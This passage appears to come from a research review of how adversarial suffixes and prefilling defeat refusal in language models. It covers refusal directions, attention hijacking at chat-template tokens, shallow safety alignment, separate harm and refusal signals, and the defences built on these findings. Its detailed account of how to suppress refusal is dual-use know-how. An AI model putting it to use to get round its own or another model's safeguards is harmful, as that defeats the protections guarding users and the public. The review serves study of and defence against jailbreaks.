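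Changing one part of a string is a more direct test of meaning. In one of the strings that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, "Phoenix" appeared in a jumble with "effectively" and "Latino", and the model wrote about a city that was the largest in Arizona. When they replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the model wrote "Canada" instead of "Arizona" and kept the rest of the text the same. In another string, changing "mushrooms" to "face" turned a phrase about the colour of the mushroom into one about the colour of the face. If these strings worked only as a whole, like passwords, changing one word would not have changed just the matching part of the output.

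Such neat cases are rare, as only about 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the output. Among these, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. Some parts of some strings therefore contribute their ordinary meanings, but many others contribute nothing that a person would recognize as meaning.

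Adversarial suffixes may depend even less on meaning than evil twins do. An evil twin has to convey a whole request because it is the only prompt the model gets. A suffix follows a request written in ordinary language, so it only has to change how the model responds to that request.

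## Interventions that trace how a suffix suppresses refusal

An adversarial suffix leaves the words of the request unchanged, so it must take effect somewhere between the request and the first word of the reply. To find out where, researchers alter a model's internal activity while it runs and check whether it still refuses. Almost all of this work is about refusals, which are easy to recognize and are what most adversarial suffixes are designed to prevent.

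### How a request reaches the reply

In a language model, each token starts as a list of numbers called an embedding, and every layer adds to those numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Some additions depend only on the token's own numbers, and the rest come from attention, the only step that moves information from one token to another.

Each layer has several attention heads. For a given token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and these weights add up to 1. The head multiplies a transformed copy of each token's numbers by that token's weight and adds the results to the residual stream. In "Which continent is Kenya in?", a head at the question mark might put most of its weight on "continent" and "Kenya".

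Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix cannot change what the network computes at the tokens of the request before it. The chat-template tokens come after the suffix, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the residual stream at the last of them. The suffix can therefore influence that word only by reaching the template tokens through attention.

### A direction that controls refusal

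Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer and every template token, they averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off in further tests while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

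Suppose the residual stream had two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference r is (4, 0). To remove this direction from an activation x, the researchers subtract the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, so (6, 3) becomes (0, 3). Adding r to an activation has the opposite effect, turning (1, 3) into (5, 3).

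When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the network, the models answered many requests that they normally refused. When they added it at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful". That reply is consistent with the direction representing danger, but also with it representing refusal and the model then producing a reason to match. Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction represents, and later researchers have looked for a separate harmfulness direction.

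*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that refusal can occupy several directions, so one direction may not be the whole mechanism. In its test on Gemma-2-2B, removing the activity typical of harmful requests at one middle layer did not produce any harmful answers to 32 requests, but a fuller intervention at the same layer did. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer, so this result does not contradict theirs.

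They then used the refusal direction to study one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions in three versions: alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last template token, the residual stream pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instruction stood alone or had a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, this alignment fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

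The researchers also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally put much of their attention on the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention moved to the suffix, and they contributed far less to refusal. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, more weight on the suffix leaves less for the request. This is a plausible mechanism, but the experiment only showed that the attention moved when the model complied, not that the move caused the compliance.

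### Cutting and restoring the path from the suffix

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested the cause directly and on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it carried out the request, and the researchers counted scores of 0.65 or higher as successes.

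The search tailored each suffix to a single request, but most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers wanted to know what distinguished the widely effective suffixes from the rest.

Ben-Tov and colleagues began with attention knockout, which sets the attention weights between two groups of tokens to zero in every layer. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the remaining weights grow so they still add up to 1. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the blocked path. They took 1,000 prompts on which the suffix had succeeded and blocked the suffix's paths to later tokens one at a time.

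Blocking the path from the suffix to the chat-template tokens restored refusal almost every time, while blocking the path from the suffix to the words of the reply did so only occasionally. The second result is more informative, because the model could have drawn on the suffix directly as it produced the reply, and this turned out to matter little. The first is less surprising, since cutting the suffix off from the template tokens is close to deleting it at the moment when the model chooses its first word.

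To test whether the suffix does more than make the model open with "Sure", the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves (prefilling) and let the model continue. Blocking the path to the template tokens still made the attack fail in more than 60% of cases for most suffixes. GCG suffixes also made prefilled replies more likely to comply than a row of exclamation marks did. The suffixes therefore also affected what came after the opening, even though the search had optimized only the opening.

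Activation patching tests whether activity at a given place in the model is enough to produce a behaviour, by copying that activity from one run into another. Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request. They left the failed prompt unchanged and replaced only what attention passed to its template tokens with the recording from the successful run. The model then complied in most cases. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the reply made it work slightly more often, and extending it further added little.

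The patch copies everything that attention delivers to the template tokens, including whatever came from the request. It therefore cannot show whether the suffix works by adding its own contribution or by displacing the request's.

Interventions of this kind can also fail, which makes the successful ones more credible. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) identified the three internal features that each of four successful attacks activated most strongly. Setting these features to zero did not restore refusal for any of the attacks, so a feature can respond strongly to an attack without being what makes it work.

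### How much of the final signal comes from the suffix

To separate the suffix's contribution from the request's, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let y be everything that attention adds to the last template token in one layer, and let c be the part that comes from a particular group of tokens. The score for that group is:

dominance = (c · y) / (y · y)

The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. Each group's score measures how much of the total the group supplies along the total's direction, and the scores add up to 1.

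Suppose, for example, that the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (1, −1), and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 0), and its dot product with itself is 16. The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75, and the request scores (1 × 4 − 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.25. The second components cancel in the total, so they add nothing to either score.

The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests, averaging the scores over the upper half of the layers. The other kinds were random text, irrelevant facts, style instructions, forceful demands for a harmless opening such as a French greeting, and handwritten instructions to comply. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other kind. In one example they traced layer by layer, the request's contribution began fading early in the network, and the suffix's contribution dominated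 in the later layers. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of what attention contributed.

The handwritten instructions can also make a model comply, but a GCG suffix had far more influence on the template tokens than a plain-English demand for the same thing. This counts against the idea that the suffix is simply an instruction in a language people cannot read, although a string could carry some meaning and also have an unusually strong influence.

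More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance (where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62, and close to zero in the first and last layers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance scores.

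These correlations are moderate, so much of the variation in universality has some other source. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the 1,200 suffixes for Gemma came from only 300 searches. The set includes suffixes from intermediate steps of those searches, so some are earlier versions of others.

The relation held even among prompts the model had refused, which rules out compliance itself as the cause of the high scores. The result also means that a suffix can be highly dominant and still fail. The content a suffix adds to the template tokens presumably matters as well as the amount, but the score measures only the amount. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) does consider content. It found that, among a suffix's own properties, the strongest factor in transfer between models was how far the suffix pushed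 activity away from the refusal direction.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also used their finding as a defence. They took the top 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, ranked by weight, and cut them to a tenth of their size. On prompts chosen so that 60% of the attacks originally succeeded, this lowered the success rate to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on harmless instructions and on a test of general knowledge fell by at most about two percentage points. Ordinary requests evidently do not depend much on the few very strong connections that the suffixes use.

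When a suffix succeeds, the model must still have access to the request's topic and details, because a reply only counted as a success if it carried out that particular request. The reply's tokens can attend directly to the request, without going through the template tokens. The suffix seems to remove the request's influence where the model chooses between refusing and complying, while leaving its content available for writing the answer.

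*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* found that GCG suffixes fool small safety classifiers through a few neurons in the early layers, so a suffix can work through mechanisms other than attention.

### Why so much depends on the first few words

The template tokens are such an effective target because training puts the refusal at the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. It gave both versions the same harmful request and the same harmful answer, and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each token of the answer. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which suggests that safety training had mostly changed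 how the models began their answers.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then supplied refusal openings to the base models. The base version of Llama gave a harmful answer 68.6% of the time without an opening and 2.1% of the time after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal after pretraining, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by teaching the model to start one.

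Qi and colleagues exposed the weakness of this shortcut by prefilling the first tokens of a harmful answer. As the prefilled text got longer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50%. They call this problem shallow safety alignment. GCG exploits the same weakness by searching for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing.

They trace it to the training data and the training method. People who write example responses have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to practice recovering from.

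*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) turned this into a mathematical argument. As a harmless example, suppose developers train a model to reply in French by penalizing replies in English. The first word largely determines whether the model is penalized, since "La" makes a penalty unlikely and "The" makes it nearly certain. The penalty therefore pushes training strongly towards "La". After "La capitale du Kenya", every likely next word leads to the same low penalty, so the penalty doesn't push training towards any of them over the others.

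In Young's notation, h_t is the expected harm of the finished reply given its first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the training gradient is the average of:

Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | earlier tokens))

The covariance measures whether the tokens that training could make more likely are also the ones that change the expected harm. If the first k tokens fully determine how harmful the reply will be, the expected harm h_t stays constant after them and the covariance is exactly zero. If they nearly determine it, the contribution is small. Young concludes that better data or longer training under the standard objective cannot produce deep alignment, and proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover from a bad beginning.

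The proof is about where the pressure to change comes from. A network uses the same weights at every position, so pressure at the first token can still alter behaviour at the hundredth. Measurements by Qi and colleagues suggest this effect is weak in practice.

Young's formula applies to training that scores whole replies. Instruction tuning scores every token, so it could teach the later tokens too. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why it mostly doesn't. Given the start of a refusal, base versions of Llama already assign a high probability to the tokens that follow, and tokens that a model already predicts well change it little in training. Their theorem assumes that these probabilities approach 1, but the measured ones levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the measurements as support for a weaker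 version of the claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a broader explanation, that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction.

### What happens after the first words

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly stop refusing once a harmful reply is under way, but that signs of refusal remain in their internal activity. This suggests that refusal does not depend entirely on the reply's opening. On several open models, prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, kept refusing for longer, but did so less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

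Qi and colleagues proposed training models on replies that start with harmful text and then turn into refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way. After 500 tokens of prefilled harmful text, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never refused. The protection still weakened as the prefilled text grew longer.

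The researchers then inserted the chat-template tokens again partway through the harmful reply, as if the model were about to begin a new answer. Many models stopped and refused, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. A probe on the activity at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, while the same kind of probe did worse at the last ordinary word of the reply. So the models had the information needed to refuse partway through the reply, but had learned to act on it only at the tokens that mark the start of a turn.

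Training has tied refusal to a few fixed tokens, so a suffix can prevent refusal by controlling what information reaches those tokens.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked earlier in the prompt, at the request itself. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed only in a key word, such as "How to make a cake?" and the same question about a weapon. They copied activity from the harmful run into the harmless one, a few layers and one token position at a time, and recorded where this made the model refuse the harmless request. Across 40 pairs, the key word had a strong effect in all layers. The tokens just after it had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the effect was weaker at the end of the prompt.

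An adversarial suffix can suppress the signal at the end of the prompt, but it cannot change the activity just after the key word, because the suffix comes later. This follows from the network's design and is not in itself evidence that the model resists the suffix. The earlier activity is useful in practice if it can identify an attack. Hu and colleagues trained a detector on it, using ordinary harmful and harmless requests and excluding known attacks. On three models, the detector caught 85% to 97% of GCG prompts, compared with 64% to 83% for a simple probe, at a setting that also flagged 10% of a set of deliberately tricky harmless questions. Their copying experiments show that this activity is enough to trigger a refusal, but not that every refusal needs it.

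Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can lose a refusal at their template tokens even without an adversarial suffix. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and tracked its score through the model's reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the fixed template tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The probe was trained only on the final position, so its scores at earlier positions may not mean quite the same thing. But Yin and colleagues also found a small set of attention heads that suppressed refusal at these tokens, and disabling about 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

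An agreeable first word is also a weaker sign of compliance in these reasoning models, because they begin their reasoning with words such as "Okay" and "Alright". *First Token Matters* (2026) followed these openings through the layers and found that they rose towards the top of the predictions whether or not the final answer was harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the chain of thought itself influences whether the model refuses, and that for some requests different lines of reasoning from the same prompt lead to different decisions.

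*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made use of this by training models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. The changes from training were spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded after it. Replacing the decision with its opposite changed the safety of the reply accordingly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of safe replies in conversations that built up to a harmful request rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Refusals of harmless questions also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test. The decision still comes early and controls the rest of the reply, but the model now writes an assessment of the user's intent first.

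### How far the findings extend beyond refusal

The detailed evidence on suffixes comes from small open models. Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their work on a model with 2 billion parameters and checked parts of it on two others with up to 8 billion. They studied only suffixes produced by GCG. Ma and colleagues note that later rounds of safety training have made models substantially more robust to single prompts of this kind. The mechanism may differ in a model that GCG can no longer jailbreak.

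Refusal is also an unusual case of following instructions, because the opening words settle whether the model refuses or complies. A request for three benefits of yoga has to influence the content of the whole answer. The explanations from Young and from Lyu and colleagues would apply to other behaviours that the opening settles, such as the choice of language or tone. There are signs of this in preference training. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one is often concentrated in the early tokens.

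Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured dominance on harmless requests, where GCG suffixes again scored unusually high. Dominance does not measure whether the model still answered those requests well. A direct test would use a suffix that makes a model name Kenya's capital when the user asks which continent Kenya is in, then block the suffix's path to the template tokens and check whether the model answers "Africa" again. If it did, the weakness would affect how models settle on a response in general. If the wrong answer remained, the suffix would have to be acting on the content of the reply by a different route.

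## Whether a model still recognises harm when a suffix makes it comply

When a suffix prevents a refusal, the model may still represent the request as harmful, or it may no longer do so. The refusal direction could be weak in either case, so researchers can't distinguish the two by measuring it. They need a signal that tracks harm whether or not the model refuses, and they need to measure how the suffix affects that signal.

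### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal that chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 recognise harm even when they comply. They had noticed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's message were missing, even though the request itself was unchanged. This suggested that the refusal forms at the template tokens, and that the model might recognise the harm before it reaches them.

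To check, they compared the model's activity at the last token of the instruction with its activity at the last template token. When a model behaves correctly, harm and refusal go together, so either one could explain a difference in activity. The informative cases are the mistakes, where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At each position, the researchers scored an activation h by whether it looked more like the refused harmful requests or the accepted harmless ones:

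score(h) = cos(h, refused harmful group) − cos(h, accepted harmless group)

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive score means h is closer to the refused harmful group.

At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted still had hidden states similar to those of other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused still had hidden states similar to those of other harmless requests. At the last template token, the hidden states instead grouped these mistakes by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. Of the positions that Zhao and colleagues tried, only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in all three models. None of these requests contained a jailbreak.

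This result complicates the earlier interpretation of false refusals. A model may represent a question about how to kill a frozen computer program as harmless but still refuse to answer because of a shallow cue.

The researchers raise an objection to their own interpretation. The activity at the last template token might also encode harm, if the model sometimes misjudges a request by the time it reaches that token. A harmful request that the model accepts would then look harmless at that position because the model had come to treat it as harmless. Comparing activations cannot rule this out, so the researchers used steering, in which they added a direction to the model's activity and observed what changed.

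The *harmfulness direction* is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the instruction. In Llama 2, it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions do different things.

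### A question that reverses the usual answer

Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which a model that recognized harm would give an agreeable answer. They restated each request as something the user wants and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The table shows two examples from their conference slides.

| What the user wants | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
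|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a weapon | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary request for a cake recipe makes the model refuse, but adding it here makes the model answer "Certainly". If the direction merely promoted words of refusal, it would have pushed the model towards "No" in both settings. It seems instead to change the judgement on which the model bases its answer.

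The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear. The model had already answered "No" about the cake, so the unchanged answer is only weak evidence that its judgement stayed the same. The direction could have slightly raised the perceived harm while pushing harder towards "No". The weapon example is more informative because the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which denies that the request could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction directly triggers words that mean refusal. That explanation fits both examples, but it also suggests that the direction may have more to do with saying "no" than with deciding not to help.

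Two further results support the view that recognising harm and refusing are separate. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests changed its behaviour but had little effect on its internal harm signal. The harmfulness direction also varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did. Several kinds of harm detector feeding a single refusal mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would a set of topic detectors with no general concept of harm.

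### What happens to the harm signal under attack

Zhao and colleagues applied their harm and refusal scores to three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewrites and handwritten prompt templates. Overall, the refusal score fell to the accepting side. The harm score stayed high for only some of the jailbreaks, and the abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* limits the claim to "certain jailbreak methods".

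Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned to flag unsafe text. On persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. For jailbreaks in general, including suffixes, they claim only that their detector did about as well as Llama Guard or better.

When a prompt includes an adversarial suffix, the meaning of a high harm score depends on which token researchers treat as the end of the instruction. If they measure the score at the last word of the original request, no suffix can change it, because the suffix comes later. A high score there would show that the model registered the harm, but not that this information reached the point where it chose a response. A high score at the last token of the suffix would show that the harm signal persisted even though the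 suffix could have lowered it.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that different jailbreaks affect different signals. In Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt that gives the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR, which rewrites the request's wording, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal intact. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. So some jailbreaks do appear to stop the model from recognising harm, at least while it reads the prompt.

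Chua and colleagues then measured the harm signal over the first 32 tokens of the reply. It was strong again for the persona and PAIR, and moderate for the disguised code. They conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while producing it. But by that point the harmful text is part of the model's input, so the signal may come from the reply rather than from any earlier recognition of what the user wanted.

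They left out GCG, citing the earlier analysis by Arditi and colleagues, which did not measure a separate harmfulness direction.

### Evidence that jailbreaks make requests look safe

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, concludes that jailbreaks distort a model's perception of harm, so that harmful requests look safe. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. He, Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models. To train probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, they used 200 pairs of prompts in which GPT-4 had turned a harmful request into a similar safe one, for example by changing "steal" to "protect". Probes trained on 70% of this data were about 99% accurate on the rest from around the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B onwards.

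The researchers read the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. They also found the output words that each probe's direction promotes most. For two of the three kinds of probe, the "safe" direction promoted words such as "Sure" and "certain", while the "harmful" direction promoted "cannot" and, for one of them, "Sorry". These are the words a model uses to comply or refuse, so the probes may well have learned to predict the response, although He and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the probes track safety.

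The results for GCG suffixes were mixed. In one example from Llama-2-7B, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most likely words in the later layers, and "Sure" became clearly more likely only in the last few. *JailbreakScope* also identified the attention head in each model that contributes most to refusal and the one that contributes most to agreement. In the table, 1 for the refusal head means it was as active as on ordinary harmful prompts, and 1 for the agreement head means it was as active as on ordinary safe prompts. DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction, is included for comparison.

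| Model | Refusal head, GCG | Agreement head, GCG | Refusal head, DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

On average, the refusal head in Llama-2-7B was as active with a GCG suffix as without one, while the agreement head was nearly as active as on a safe prompt. The suffix seems to have outweighed the refusal signal without removing it. But GCG succeeded on only 24% of requests to Llama-2-7B, so if these averages include failed attacks, they overstate how active the refusal head is when a suffix works.

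He and colleagues also found that jailbreaks the probe scored as safer shifted the two heads more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Some of that agreement comes from their method, because they used the probes' directions to choose the words "Sure" and "Sorry" and then used those words to choose the heads.

### Evidence that harm stays readable

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues seem to show the reverse. Their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy, including when the model went on to comply. When they wrapped harmful requests in framings such as role-play, refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of probes in the middle layers fell by only 6%. They call this a gap between recognition and enforcement.

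That description is too generous, given the probe's training data. The harmful examples were 1,000 sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable image descriptions, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. Liu and colleagues matched the sentence structure of the two sets, but a probe could still separate them by subject matter. In Qwen3-4B, the probe already worked well after the first layer, where the model has done little of the processing needed to infer intent.

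Results on other data also suggest that the detectors respond to subject matter. On a mixed collection that included tweets, a detector combining several layers was about 84% accurate, but its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was only between 0.60 and 0.78, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Liu and colleagues say that separability does not imply that a model "understands" malicious intent.

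This study also provides little evidence about optimized prompts, because the suffixes in its layer-by-layer analysis were ordinary phrases, such as ones presenting the request as fictional or artistic. The researchers used a GCG-style search only against their own detectors. It fooled a probe on a single layer every time, after 13 steps on average, but succeeded at most 58% of the time against the combined detector. A probe that is highly accurate on ordinary prompts can therefore still be fooled by a search that targets it.

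### Suffixes and a large dictionary of concepts

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) studied optimized suffixes directly, with a much broader set of measurements. They had other language models write about two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty about one's limits and overclaiming. For each pair, they subtracted the average activation for one concept's stories from the average for the other's. They could use the resulting concept vectors to find suitable examples in real conversations and web pages.

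In October 2026 they reported how suffixes from a variant of GCG moved three chat models along these vectors. The largest shifts at the last template token, before the reply began, were towards concepts such as harmful-content generation, secret disclosure and proxy objectives (pursuing a stand-in for the real goal). In Qwen3-8B, fulfilling coded requests was also among the three largest shifts.

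These labels are suggestive, but any four would have sounded relevant to safety, because the researchers chose all 1,036 pairs for their relevance to AI safety and displayed the four with the largest shifts in each model. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a strong reading on one vector can come from a neighbouring or correlated direction.

They also steered the models against these shifts. The average score for harmful compliance fell from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 in Llama-3.1-8B, while the models still refused almost no harmless requests. Steering in random directions at matching strength lowered the scores to 0.377 and 0.332. About a third of the improvement in Qwen could therefore come from disturbing the attack in any direction. The rest is good evidence that these directions affect compliance, but it doesn't show whether the model recognizes the request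 as harmful.

### How much of the conflict is real

Token position explains most of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents harm at the end of the instruction and its coming response at the last template token. The study by He and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, and its "safe" direction promotes "Sure". Scherbakov and colleagues also used the last template token, and saw movement towards producing harmful content. A model that is about to comply with a harmful request could produce both results, so "safe" in one study and "harmful-content generation" in the other may describe much the same change.

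Two of the studies tested PAIR, which provides a check on this explanation. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR suppressed the model's harm signal and activated its refusal signal. *JailbreakScope* classified PAIR prompts as harmful right up to the final layers, and the words it decoded were refusals. These results conflict if *JailbreakScope*'s probe measures harm, but agree if it measures refusal.

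The results also depend on which layer is probed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27, so a probe in the middle of the network could easily mix them up. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad found that the harm reading at the last token rises steadily with depth for harmful prompts, so a reading from any single layer is hard to interpret.

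Differences between models and suffixes may explain the remaining disagreement. Arditi and colleagues found that the attention heads behind refusal contributed far less when they added their suffix to requests for Qwen 1.8B, whereas the refusal head in Llama-2-7B stayed fully active on GCG prompts. Both studies measured activity at the end of the prompt, so position cannot explain the difference. The Qwen study tested eight heads with a single suffix, while the Llama study tested one head with many suffixes, and no experiment covers both setups.

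The best-supported account of optimized suffixes is that they weaken or outweigh the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The model's activations at the words of the request still contain information about harm, because the suffix comes later and cannot change them. There is much less evidence on whether the activations after the suffix also contain that information.

### What probing and steering can establish

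A probe shows that a classifier can extract some information from a model's activity, but the model itself may never use that information. A model trained to reply only in English could still clearly represent whether the question was in French, and a probe would detect this even if it had no effect on the reply. He and colleagues warn that high accuracy in their own probes is no evidence that a model relies on the distinction when it refuses.

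A probe with two categories also has to put every prompt into one of them, so it might label a jailbreak prompt "safe" when the model's activity resembles neither group. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found that jailbreak prompts moved out of the region that harmful prompts occupy and formed regions of their own instead of joining the harmless ones. It also found that harmful and harmless activity overlapped in most layers, with no clear straight boundary between them, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect probes reported elsewhere.

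Better comparisons can narrow down what a probe has learned. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a handwritten harmless one that has the same topic, grammar and output format, and presents both with and without the role-play. A signal that distinguishes the harmful request from the harmless one is then less likely to reflect subject matter. The same design would also separate the effect of an optimized suffix from the effect of the harm.

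Steering tests whether changing the signal changes the behaviour, which probing cannot do. When steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about a cake from "No" to "Certainly", the model must be able to use that direction to answer a question about harm. This supports the view that chat models represent something about harm separately from their habit of refusing, and counts against the bleakest reading, that they have only learned to tie surface cues to responses.

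The same experiment does not show that the model was using the direction while a suffix made it comply. Zhao and colleagues steered requests without jailbreaks, and adding a vector can push a network into a state that no real prompt would produce. Their question also offered only two answers. A direction that tracked dangerous topics could produce the same result without representing what a particular user intends.

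Chua and colleagues tried to link the harm signal to refusal by training models to activate the two together. On average, jailbreaks succeeded less than a quarter as often afterwards on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. We would expect this result if the models already had the relevant information and lacked only the connection to refusal. But the training also directly taught the models to write refusals to harmful requests, which could account for some of the gain. The researchers also designed and tested the method for jailbreaks other than optimized suffixes.

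## Training experiments in which the instructions are altered or removed

An optimized prompt shows what a finished model responds to, but not how training made it respond that way. To study that, researchers change the training data. In several experiments, models tuned on instructions with the meaning removed performed nearly as well as models tuned on the original instructions. They should have performed clearly worse if instruction tuning teaches a model to act on the meaning of instructions, and researchers disagree about why they didn't.

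### Early experiments with irrelevant and simplified instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same kind of task in which "nobody" had worked as a trigger. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the two sentences. Some described the task properly, such as by asking "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence. Others described a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news, or included an unrelated remark about boiling bonito flakes. A few contained only the two sentences. They gave models a small number of examples in each format, usually as training data, and compared how quickly the models learned.

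Every model tested, from 235 million to 175 billion parameters, learned as quickly with the remark about bonito flakes as with a proper instruction. The added text still affected the models, because most did far worse without it, and at least some of the misleading instructions slowed their learning.

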